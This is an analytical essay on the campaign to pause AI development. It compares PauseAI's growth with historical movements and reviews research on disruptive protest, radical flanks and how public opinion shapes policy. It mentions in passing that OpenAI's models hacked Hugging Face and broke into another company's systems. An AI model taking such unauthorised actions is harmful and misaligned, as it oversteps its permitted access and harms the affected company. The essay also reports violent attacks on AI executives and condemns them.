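Organisers of the Million Mom March claimed that 750,000 people came to Washington on Mother's Day in 2000 to demand stricter gun laws. The appeal to mothers had worked, but the new organisation could not keep most of them involved. It ran short of money and merged with an established lobbying group in 2001.

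Goss's account fits the campaign to pause AI uncomfortably well. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. PauseAI's central demand is an international treaty, which no local group can win. But its French chapter has found smaller tasks, such as asking candidates in municipal elections to sign AI safety pledges. Volunteers can finish this task and count how many candidates sign.

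### The campaign against the slave trade

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes encouragement from the British campaign against the slave trade, which had many of the things gun control lacked. On 22 May 1787, twelve men met in a London printing shop and formed a committee to abolish the trade. Nine were Quakers, members of a small Protestant group that had already turned against slavery. The committee opposed slavery itself but decided to attack only the trade, because Parliament plainly had power over British shipping, whereas colonial planters would defend slavery as a property right.

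The Quakers already had meetings across the country, as well as printers and merchants who were used to writing to one another. Thomas Clarkson, one of the three Anglicans on the committee, travelled thousands of miles to interview sailors, collect shackles and other evidence, and encourage local committees. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an autobiography in 1789 and toured Britain to promote it.

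Some towns moved faster than London. Around the end of 1787, more than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the trade, about a fifth of the town's population. Its campaigners then paid for newspaper advertisements asking other towns to do the same. Petitioning grew with each later campaign, although the purpose changed:

| Year | Purpose | Petitions | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
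| 1788 | End the slave trade | About 100 | At least 60,000 |
| 1792 | End the slave trade | 519 | About 390,000 |
| 1814 | Stop France from reviving its slave trade | More than 800 | About 750,000 |
| 1833 | End slavery in the colonies | More than 5,000 | About 1.3 million |

Britain had about ten million people in 1792, so roughly 4% of them signed that year.

The House of Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88 in April 1791. William Fox then published a pamphlet urging people to stop buying sugar grown by slaves. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people gave it up. Women could not vote, and few signed the early petitions. But they generally chose what their households ate, so they could join the boycott, and they often led it.

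Fox calculated that a family that used five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or death by going without it for 21 months. The estimate was doubtful, since planters could sell their sugar elsewhere. But it was a clever answer to the free-rider problem because, unlike someone signing a petition, each family could believe it had saved somebody even if its neighbours went on eating sugar.

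In April 1792 the Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed the matter. Britain went to war with revolutionary France the following year, and the government began to treat popular political societies as a threat. A successful uprising of enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had also alarmed many members of Parliament. Public campaigning faded, and the London committee stopped meeting for several years.

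Mass petitions contributed little to the breakthrough. In 1806 the abolitionists persuaded Parliament to stop British traders from supplying slaves to enemy colonies, partly by presenting this as a war measure. A year later the Commons voted 283 to 16 to end the British slave trade entirely.

Slavery itself lasted another generation. A new national society began campaigning in 1823, and from 1831 some of its members sent paid lecturers around the country to found local branches. At the end of that year, tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica, which convinced many politicians that slavery could not last. Parliamentary reform in 1832 weakened the planters' influence and gave the vote to more of their opponents. The Slavery Abolition Act followed in 1833. It paid the owners £20 million, and most of the people it freed had to keep working for them without wages until 1838.

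Miller is right that the abolitionists won over much of the public in only about five years. But that support collapsed without producing a ban, and the campaign survived the 1790s because a few committed people and the Quakers' network remained.

### Acting for oneself and for others

An ally movement is one whose members act mainly for somebody else. Da Rui and Fournes think much of the public may see AI safety as this kind of movement, one that acts for future generations. They expect the movement to grow faster once people see that their own lives are at stake, because in their view self-interested movements have historically outperformed ally movements. They give no source for this claim.

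The Chartists, a mostly working-class British movement, wanted the vote for themselves. In 1842 they brought Parliament a petition with more than three million signatures, over twice as many as the abolitionists collected in 1833. The Commons voted 287 to 49 against hearing the petitioners. Later parliaments granted most of the Chartists' demands, but long after the movement had collapsed. The Chartists were asking Parliament to share its own power, whereas the abolitionists had asked it to change a trade. This difference seems to have mattered more than whose interests each movement served.

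The claim still has some merit. Allies can leave when they lose interest, as many of the abolitionists' supporters did in the 1790s. After Freedom Summer, most of the students went home, while black Mississippians carried on because they lived there. Enslaved people's rebellions also helped to end slavery, so abolition was never purely the work of allies. A proper test would need a list of movements chosen regardless of outcome, and would have to deal with the many that mix both kinds of supporter.

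Olson's inequality suggests that self-interest helps mobilise people when each has a lot to lose and some chance of affecting the decision, as when a council is considering a data centre whose cooling fans 200 households will hear. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that the supporter list of the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland grew from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland. Extinction would affect each person far more than a noisy fan, but the benefit of preventing it is spread over everyone alive. Persuading people that they are personally in danger would therefore not give PauseAI the Scottish charity's advantage.

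### PauseAI's size and growth

PauseAI's record is modest in size but impressive for the money. Da Rui and Fournes put its total spending since 2023 at under $600,000, which it used to build groups in more than 15 countries. The AI industry's network of political funds started with over 160 times as much. These figures exclude PauseAI US, which is a separate organisation.

A national group can involve very few people. The French chapter, which da Rui and Fournes present as the model for the others, had just over a hundred paying members by mid-2026. It also had paid staff and had started ten local groups in about six months. Early groups elsewhere sometimes collapsed when one or two volunteers became busy or moved away.

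In Han's terms, PauseAI both mobilises and organises. Its online tool lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute, and its first international campaign sent thousands of emails in 14 countries. About 80 people attended its training conference in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian group. Da Rui and Fournes want organisers to train their own successors, so that growth does not depend on hiring.

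London is the best place to judge PauseAI's growth, because several sources report the size of its protests there. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, describes the first, and Transformer reports on those of 2025 and February 2026:

| Date | Protest | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first, outside Google DeepMind | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK with Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at its peak |
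| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK | "Hundreds", or roughly 1,000 |

The higher figure for November comes from ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026). On the day, News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported only "hundreds".

PauseAI UK said in the spring that attendance was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the 300 people who came in February would have become about 720 by 21 November. A crowd of 1,000 would mean attendance had doubled about every five months, and a crowd of 500 about every twelve. The claim has held up fairly well, especially as PauseAI had shared the February march with other organisations. But a trend based on so few protests is unreliable, and the last of them came after the alarming news of the summer and September.

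Even if attendance keeps doubling at that rate, a mass movement is years away. PauseAI UK imagines a million people marching in Westminster. Getting there from 1,000 would take another ten doublings, until autumn 2032. The group also hopes for 10,000 dedicated volunteers, and a commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* calculated that reaching that number from five or ten would also take about six years. Many of the group's members expect superhuman AI before then. Growth also slows as a group runs out of people who are easy to recruit, though PauseAI is nowhere near that size.

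### Building before a crisis

Da Rui and Fournes do not expect steady growth to be enough. They argue that a pause will almost certainly depend on a sudden event that brings in huge numbers of people for a short time, and that only a movement built beforehand can make use of it. They cite the activists Mark and Paul Engler, who call such an event a "moment of the whirlwind".

The Montgomery bus boycott is a good example. Jo Ann Robinson and the Women's Political Council, a group of black professional women in Alabama, had warned the mayor of a possible boycott in 1954. When police arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her bus seat in December 1955, Robinson spent the night copying tens of thousands of leaflets. The boycott began four days later. Churches helped organise car pools, and people stayed off the buses for more than a year.

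However, a crisis can produce its own organisers. Shannon Watts, a mother in Indiana, started a Facebook page the day after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. The page became Moms Demand Action, which soon had chapters across the country. In November 2018, more than 280,000 people joined the first day of France's yellow vest protests, which had begun online as a complaint about fuel tax.

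The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that crowds which gather this quickly often cannot agree on what to do next, because they have had no practice making decisions together. The yellow vests never settled on leaders who could negotiate for them. Moms Demand Action lasted longer, with help from an existing gun control group and money from that group's founder, Michael Bloomberg. Prior organisation therefore seems more necessary for keeping a crowd together than for drawing one.

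The objection to PauseAI's plan is that small protests rarely grow. People remember the few that did and forget the many that fizzled out after a year. If growth depends mostly on events, a group that spends three years holding small protests may be no better placed than somebody who starts a Facebook page on the right day.

The warnings of September 2026 gave PauseAI a chance to test its plan. In June it had been getting about 200 volunteer applications a month, or fewer than 50 a week. According to Formosa Deportiva, sign-ups rose to about 100 a week after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which would have been hard to do without an existing organisation.

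Many more people took the easier step of signing up to the campaign. Foot reports that tens of thousands did so within days. Even if only 20,000 of them were British, and everyone who marched in London in November was among them, at least 19 in 20 of the British sign-ups did not march. PauseAI had prepared for a crisis, but not for one of this size. It had admitted in June that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in, and its weekly applications then rose about fifteenfold.

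Events were not enough to increase turnout in San Francisco, where Stop the AI Race drew about 150 people to OpenAI's headquarters on 14 November, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), a Greek report. That is within the range of estimates for the group's March protest, whereas London's crowd had roughly tripled over a similar period. Both cities had organisers before September, so organisation alone cannot explain the difference.

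Other groups have tried to save time by recruiting organisations that already have members, as the abolitionists did with the Quakers. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a call to protest across the United States on 20 October, lists eighteen partners, including the nurses' union National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered one of the rallies. On 5 December, Pull the Plug marched through London with support from Amnesty International and others. News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that opponents of data centres came from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff.

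By these rough counts, the broader coalition did not clearly attract more people than PauseAI had two weeks earlier with a narrower demand. The November marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* spoke mainly about extinction, whereas many in February had talked about data centres and artists' work. A handful of interviews is weak evidence, but PauseAI may now be able to gather several hundred people in London who share its central fear.

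This is many more than the two people of 2023, but still far too few to worry a government. In June, PauseAI expected its money to run out in October, but it was still organising in late November. Da Rui and Fournes say they need about $300,000 a year to survive and $1 million to grow as planned. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement within two years. Before paying for that, a donor could ask how many of the 681 people who volunteered in the week of Coxon's warning are still active, and how many now lead a group.

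## What protest and disruption do to public support

A peaceful march by several hundred people, like PauseAI's in London in November 2026, is easy to ignore. Campaigners who block a road get more attention, but they annoy many of the people who notice them. Some of those people may dislike only the protesters, while others may turn against the cause or quieter groups that share it.

### The activist's dilemma

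The psychologist Matthew Feinberg once struggled to sympathise with protesters blocking a path on the Berkeley campus, although he supported their cause, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. He later ran the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020) with Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. The 3,399 participants, a total reported by the Spanish-language psychology site Psyciencia, read about moderate or extreme protests, such as ones for animal rights, against abortion or against Donald Trump. An extreme protest was one that people saw as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both.

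In all six experiments, people supported a movement less after reading about its more extreme protests. In five of them, this reaction also lowered support for the movement's central aims. Even sympathisers reacted this way. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who held up his supporters' cars. Participants tended to find such actions immoral and felt less connected to the protesters, so they identified less with the movement. This is a problem for recruitment, because people tend to join groups they identify with.

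In a later experiment, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described an animal rights group to 1,116 Americans. Some read that it held peaceful marches, others that it blocked traffic and threw animal blood over delivery trucks. Average support on a seven-point scale was 3.94 for the peaceful version and 2.99 for the disruptive one. The difference is about half a standard deviation, roughly six times the effect of a typical deep-canvassing conversation, but the researchers measured support immediately and the difference may fade.

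Extreme protest attracts news coverage and puts pressure on institutions, but it can also reduce public support. Activists may not realise they face this dilemma. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally expected it to increase public support.

The notes *Feinberg et al., 2020* record an objection from James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab. Everyone in these experiments read about a protest, but in real life far more people hear about a roadblock than about a march. Suppose a march wins over one in 100 people who hear of it, and a roadblock one in 500. The roadblock still gains more supporters if its audience is more than five times as large. But if it puts off one person in 500, a larger audience means more supporters lost. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a comparison group that reads about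 no protest.

### Riots, rain and the 1968 election

The American civil rights movement is the usual counterexample to Feinberg's result. Its sit-ins and marches were highly disruptive, and in 1961 Gallup found that 57% of Americans thought such demonstrations would hurt the chances of integration in the South. Yet *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) reports that the share who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963.

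Omar Wasow, a political scientist, argues that protesters' tactics determined what the news was about. When protesters were peaceful, newspapers wrote about rights, and wrote more if the police attacked them. When protesters used violence, newspapers wrote about riots, whatever the police did. Wasow also compared counties within 100 miles of a black-led protest in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties that were not. In counties that were at least 90% white, the Democratic vote share was about 1.6 percentage points higher near peaceful protests and 2.2 to 5.4 points lower near violent ones.

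Riots do not happen at random, however, and the counties near them may have been turning against the Democrats anyway. To get around this, Wasow needed an instrument, meaning something that affected where riots happened but had no other influence on the vote. He chose rain. In April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, there were 137 violent protests, and bad weather tends to keep people indoors. If counties that stayed dry that week gave fewer votes to the Democrat Hubert Humphrey in November, riots would be a likely reason. In its simplest form, the calculation is a division:

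*effect of a riot on the vote = effect of rain on the vote ÷ effect of rain on the chance of a riot*

For example, if rain made a nearby riot 20 percentage points less likely and raised Humphrey's vote share by 1.2 points, a riot would have lowered his share by six points (1.2 ÷ −0.2 = −6). Wasow estimated losses of 5.6 and 7.9 points in mostly white counties. Ordinary regressions, which did not use rainfall, gave losses of only 1.6 to 1.8 points for the same riots.

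The method fails if rain affects votes in any other way. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 possible violations of this kind. Even a small one matters, because the division magnifies it. If 0.5 of the 1.2 points in the example had another cause, the estimated loss from a riot would fall from six points to 3.5. But rain in April could change votes in November only if it had some lasting effect. Wasow also found no clear link between the vote and rain in the days before King's death, or in the rest of April after most of the riots had ended, which makes a general effect of spring rain unlikely.

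A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that neighbouring counties get the same weather and often share political trends, so a storm may by chance hit a region whose vote was already changing. In simulations for *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015), standard tests found nonexistent effects in up to 99% of cases. Wasow's two comparison periods are reassuring, but checking hundreds of other weeks would be better. Gaurav Sood also points out in *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, that researchers can measure rain by duration or amount, over areas of different sizes, and may settle on whichever measure predicts best.

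These objections weaken the larger estimates more than the basic finding, since Wasow also found with other methods that riots reduced the Democratic vote. The claim that they lost Humphrey the presidency is less certain. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April riots, using an effect of about two points, and Humphrey won about 75% of the time. The simulation takes all the votes Humphrey regains from Richard Nixon, although George Wallace was also running. A vote regained from Wallace would have narrowed Nixon's lead by only half as much as one regained from Nixon.

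The political scientist Ryan Enos warns in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the result to the present, because racial tension was then near its peak and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. Wasow also notes that more than 750 protests turned violent in the period, and that fewer might have had a different effect or none. The study is therefore a poor guide to how one attack on an executive's house would affect opinion about AI.

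### When radicals help moderates

A movement's radical flank is its most confrontational part. It might harm moderates by making the whole movement look dangerous, or help them by making them look reasonable. Historical cases can't easily show which happens, because groups sometimes turn radical when moderates are already winning. Simpson and colleagues tested the question experimentally. Participants read about the animal rights group, then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. A second experiment, with 1,656 people, used two climate groups. In the radical version, the first group's activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

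| Outcome | First group peaceful | First group radical | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the first animal rights group (7-point scale) | 3.94 | 2.99 | −0.49 |
| Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 | +0.14 |
| Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 | +0.14 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 | +0.13 |

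The moderates gained support in both experiments, but in the animal rights experiment the radicals lost about four times as much as the moderates gained. The effect did not depend on participants' political party. Radical tactics also did not measurably reduce support for wider goals such as climate policy, which is more encouraging for activists than the results of the 2020 experiments.

Only the first group's tactics increased support for the moderates. The researchers also varied the group's demands, for instance an end to all fossil fuels within one year instead of a 15-year phase-out for cars and heating. The extreme demand made that group less popular but had no significant effect on support for the moderates. Some campaigners hope that demanding a complete halt to AI will make testing rules look modest. These results offer little support for that hope, though they also suggest that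 the demand would not harm groups that ask for less.

The conditions favoured the moderates. Participants read about two groups with different names, one straight after the other, which made the contrast obvious, and no politician or newspaper told them that the groups were the same. Simpson and colleagues make two predictions that they did not test. They expect the benefit to shrink, and perhaps become a loss, if opponents succeed in linking the two groups, and to grow if the moderates publicly distance themselves from the other group.

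### Roadblocks in Britain

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a group campaigning against new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. These increases occurred amid hostile news coverage and are consistent with the experiments. But people were not randomly assigned to hear about the protest, so those who noticed it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

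An earlier group, Insulate Britain, blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its tactics, and the group itself said it had failed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the protests nevertheless made insulation a much more prominent issue, and that moderate groups used the attention to win real policy changes.

The best British evidence comes from a randomised trial of news coverage. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, co-written by the project's leader, Vandeweerdt, gives the preliminary results. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest published in the two years to October 2025, then drew a random sample of 100, weighted towards those with more readers. They showed one article each to 2,573 people and compared them with 649 people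 who read none, which is the comparison needed to address Ozden's objection.

| What people said | No article | Change after reading an article |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is one of Britain's top problems | 13% | +13 points |
| Support for three environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3 points |
| "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | −5 points |

Vandeweerdt gives the changes as percentages, but they must be percentage points, because a trial of this size could not have detected a 13% increase on a base of 13%. Reading one article therefore doubled the share of people who named the environment as a top problem. This is less impressive than it sounds, since they had just read about the environment, and Vandeweerdt acknowledges that salience fluctuates more than the other attitudes. In a simple comparison of the two groups, the three-point gain in policy support could have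 been due to chance, so the finding must rest on a more sensitive analysis. The articles had no measurable effect on concern about climate change or on people's intentions to act.

Vandeweerdt leans towards calling the protests beneficial, reasoning that policy support matters more than whether people call themselves environmentalists. Of twelve colleagues in an informal poll, six agreed, one disagreed and five thought it too uncertain to say. Vandeweerdt's view seems right for a group that wants to change a law, but the drop in people identifying as environmentalists could matter more to a group that needs volunteers. Some readers who rejected that label, though, may have meant only that they were not like the people in the article.

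Vote Earth Now's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* describes another experiment in which people judged the protesters separately from the cause. Compared with moderate protests, extreme climate protests reduced support for the activists but raised concern about climate change and willingness to act on it. Most people have had years to form a view of climate change, which may make this separation easier. Fewer people have a settled view of AI risk, so a bad first impression of the campaigners could have more effect on public opinion of the cause.

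Disruption seems to draw public attention to an issue, which AI campaigners lack. More than half of Americans see a real risk from AI, but AI came last among voters' concerns in September 2026. A tactic that draws attention but loses some goodwill might therefore suit AI campaigners better than it suits environmentalists, whose issue is already familiar. Nobody has shown that the British results carry over to AI, and PauseAI would have to change its rules to try such a tactic, because it forbids its members to do anything illegal.

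### Hunger strikes, a threat and a firebomb

In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. They targeted AI companies rather than governments. Michael Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that a one-day protest could not pressure a company. He thought protesters had to come back every day and be annoying.

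A hunger strike harms only the person fasting and disrupts very little, so it is not an extreme protest in Feinberg's sense, and the experiments give no particular reason to expect a backlash. A strike by so few people could also easily go unnoticed. Trazzi cites the media and online attention as a sign of public support, but people also pay attention to protests they dislike.

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat, purportedly from a senior member of Stop AI, a group opposed to superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI publicly condemned violence.

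In the most serious attack, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, early on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that he was carrying a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people over shots fired at the house, then released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

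PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment. The Center for AI Safety had already distanced itself from violent language by parting with John Sherman about two weeks after making him its director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want AI shut down.

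Many people outside the field were less disapproving. Transformer found Reddit and Instagram users joking about the firebombing and offering to pay the suspect's bail. These comments show that some people's anger at technology executives outweighed their dislike of violence, but they don't measure how common that feeling was, because people who were horrified had less reason to post a joke.

Polls on AI do not isolate the effect of the attack. Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life comes closest, and the answers hardly changed between March, a few weeks before the attack, and September. This rules out a large lasting effect only if nothing else moved opinion in those six months, but OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, which may have shifted opinion too. The question is also about AI itself, while the experiments suggest that an attack would mainly reduce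 support for activists. Measuring that would require asking about PauseAI or AI safety campaigners before and after such an event.

### Whether moderates can keep their distance

Leicht expects a popular movement to discredit the policy experts who work quietly with officials. He argues that most people know little about AI safety, so the most visible activists will define it for them, and opponents will use every mistake against the whole field. He points to the damage AI safety suffered from the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor, and expects protests to attract far more coverage. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly separate. He thinks the public is very unlikely to see AI groups that way, because the same donors may fund both the movement and the policy organisations.

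In the experiments, the moderate climate group gained support even when the radical group attacked people's cars, although both were openly part of the same movement. This doesn't support the idea that sharing a cause is enough to spread the blame. But participants had just read a full description of the moderates. A voter who hears about "AI safety activists" only because of a firebombing has no second group to compare them with. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, and few AI safety groups have that kind of reputation to protect them.

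The effect of shared funding is harder to judge, because none of the participants read anything about money. Leicht's argument relies on opponents to make the connection, and Simpson and colleagues also expect the benefit to shrink or reverse when opponents do this. The industry's political funds could certainly afford advertisements that make the connection. Researchers could test the argument by showing people a report of the April attack and then a description of a policy institute, and telling half of them that the institute shares a donor with PauseAI.

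Leicht's argument is weaker against PauseAI's present campaign than against what a larger movement might become. PauseAI makes a radical demand but uses peaceful tactics, and that combination did not harm moderates in the experiments. If policy groups do suffer, violence will probably be the cause, and it is unclear that giving up on a movement would prevent it. The man arrested in April had used a public forum, and anyone can read warnings of extinction without belonging to a group.

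Transformer suggests that organised politics may prevent attacks by giving angry people something else to do. It notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that some might have feared. The suggestion is plausible, but such attacks are so rare that their absence is weak evidence. A larger movement would also attract more people whom its leaders could not supervise.

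The concern about funding applies more to officials than to the public. Few voters know who pays for AI policy research, but Leicht says senior members of the Trump administration watch the field's funding closely and readily dismiss advice they can trace to its main donors. Condemning violence will not win these officials over, because they object to the donors. They were already dismissing such advice in 2025, when the movement was tiny, so the policy groups would not regain their trust simply by staying away from protests.

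## How public pressure becomes policy, and when elites do without it

Officials can ignore an expert group whose donors they dislike, but they need voters to keep their jobs. Campaigners who want a mass movement on AI assume that politicians will pass a law if enough people demand it. However, "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), the best-known American study of the subject, found that policy responds mostly to economic elites and organised interest groups, and very little to average citizens.

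### Whether the public gets what it wants

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page analysed 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each change, they estimated support among middle-income and affluent people (those at the 90th income percentile), recorded the positions of 43 interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

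Gilens and Page found that support among middle-income people, taken alone, predicted fairly well which policy changes went through. But when they took account of what the affluent and interest groups wanted, the coefficient for middle-income people fell from 0.64 to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy, though middle-income people often got what they wanted when the affluent wanted it too.

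Such agreement is very common. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, went back to the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the changes, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. The affluent did have some advantage in getting new policies adopted. The government made 37% of the changes that only the affluent favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

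A newer objection concerns the method Gilens had used in earlier work. The views of the middle and the affluent are so similar (their correlation is 0.94) that he concentrated on changes where income groups differed by more than ten points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. These invented figures show how:

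| Support among poorer people | Chance of adoption if the affluent like the change more | Chance of adoption if the affluent like it less | Both kinds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | | 35% |
| 50% | 43% | 27% | 35% |
| 70% | | 35% | 35% |

For either kind of change, proposals with 20 points more support among poorer people are 8 points more likely to be adopted. When the two kinds are combined, poorer people's support seems to make no difference.

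This does not prove that poorer people have influence. The figures would be the same if the government listened only to the affluent, and they were always 20 points keener than poorer people on the first kind of change and 20 points less keen on the second. Enns reached a similar conclusion from simulations, and accepts that the data cannot show which income group the government follows. In a further analysis, support among the public as a whole predicted policy about as well as support from business groups. But that public includes the affluent, so this doesn't settle the argument about middle-income people either.

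The data also don't cover the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two California teachers might earn together. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who questioned Enns in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?* (2026), doubts that the correction changes the political conclusion much, since rich people still seem to rule. Enns agrees that the very rich probably have too much influence. They are the group that matters for AI policy, because a few billionaires pay for much of the campaigning.

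Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. This finding does not depend on telling income groups apart. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar to pause advanced AI had 68% support in one poll, so by this standard it is more likely to fail than to pass. AI companies mostly want to prevent new laws, so the difficulty of changing policy helps them.

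### Quiet and noisy politics

An average over 1,779 policies does not show how much people cared about each one. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the last chapter of a book on company takeover rules in Europe and Japan, Pepper Culpepper (2010) argues that business loses its special influence over an issue as the public comes to care about it.

Takeover rules matter greatly to managers, but few other people are interested in them. Politicians who don't understand the rules leave the details to expert committees, which often include managers. Journalists also need someone to explain the subject, so they quote the same people. Voters don't punish politicians for the result because they never hear of it. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians start to worry about voters, and a company's expertise counts for less.

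Business can still win a prominent public debate if it finds a simple message. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Swiss business associations lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but helped to defeat an inheritance tax by arguing that it would destroy small firms. The American evidence mostly fits the theory. According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith studied more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. But the Chamber usually campaigns on issues that unite business, which are often prominent, so its losses don't show that business is weak on issues that get little public attention.

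The theory explains why developers can lose to a few residents over a data centre while AI companies do well in Congress. A data centre is the main political issue in a small town, whereas AI as a whole ranks near the bottom of voters' national concerns. The theory also suggests that a campaign could weaken the companies by making people care more about AI, without changing anyone's mind about it.

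Like business managers, AI safety experts have relied on quiet politics, winning their early successes by advising officials who deferred to them. Culpepper notes that strong Danish unions also do well out of public view, so quiet politics favours whoever already has access to policymakers. Experts who make AI a prominent public issue give up some of this advantage, and with it much of their control over the content of the law.

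Scandals are one way to bring an issue to public attention. For *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (2026), Culpepper, Lee and Shandler had people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States read news coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In all four countries, the coverage increased support for regulating technology companies and made the issue more important to readers. Anger seemed to explain part of the change. People who came to care more about the issue were also more willing to act, but this was a correlation, and something else may have caused both.

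Participants had no competing news, so a real scandal might have a smaller effect. Still, the experiment may help explain why the warnings of September 2026 did not lift AI from the bottom of voters' concerns. Jacob Coxon mostly warned of something that might happen, whereas a scandal has a culprit who has already done something wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was closer to a scandal than Coxon's warnings were.

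### How politicians read a crowd

Politicians seldom know exactly what voters want, and protests give them some evidence. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that politicians judge protesters by their worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, which he abbreviated as WUNC. Protesters seem worthy if they look respectable, for instance because clergy or mothers with children are among them. They show unity by sharing banners and chants, numbers by filling a square, and commitment by marching through the rain.

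In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian national and regional politicians different versions of a television news report about a demonstration for a more humane asylum system, then asked for their own views. The versions varied the protesters' worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Numbers and unity had the most influence, affecting how important the politicians thought the issue was, how far they agreed with the protesters, and what they intended to do. Worthiness affected only agreement, and commitment only importance. The effects did not depend on the politicians' earlier views, although those views influenced their responses more than anything in the report did.

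The size of a protest may matter less in local politics. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests* reports an experiment with 1,003 local politicians, who responded best to peaceful protests. Large protests mainly influenced what a party put on its agenda. Both experiments measured what politicians said they would do, which may overstate how responsive they are in practice.

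The political economist Susanne Lohmann offers a different account of what a crowd reveals. In the model in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993), each person knows a little about how well the present policy works, perhaps from their own job or neighbourhood. Taking part in a protest has a cost. Extremists take part whatever they know, because they want to influence the leader's decision in any case. People who hardly care stay at home. Only the people in between, whom Lohmann calls activist moderates, let their experience decide, so only their presence tells the leader anything. In a simplified form, the leader calculates

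*informative turnout = total turnout − expected turnout of extremists*

and changes policy if the result passes some threshold. Suppose a mayor expects 500 regular protesters at any march and would reconsider a plan if 2,000 other people objected. A crowd of 2,000 contains only 1,500 others, so the mayor does nothing. A crowd of 3,000 contains 2,500, and the mayor backs down.

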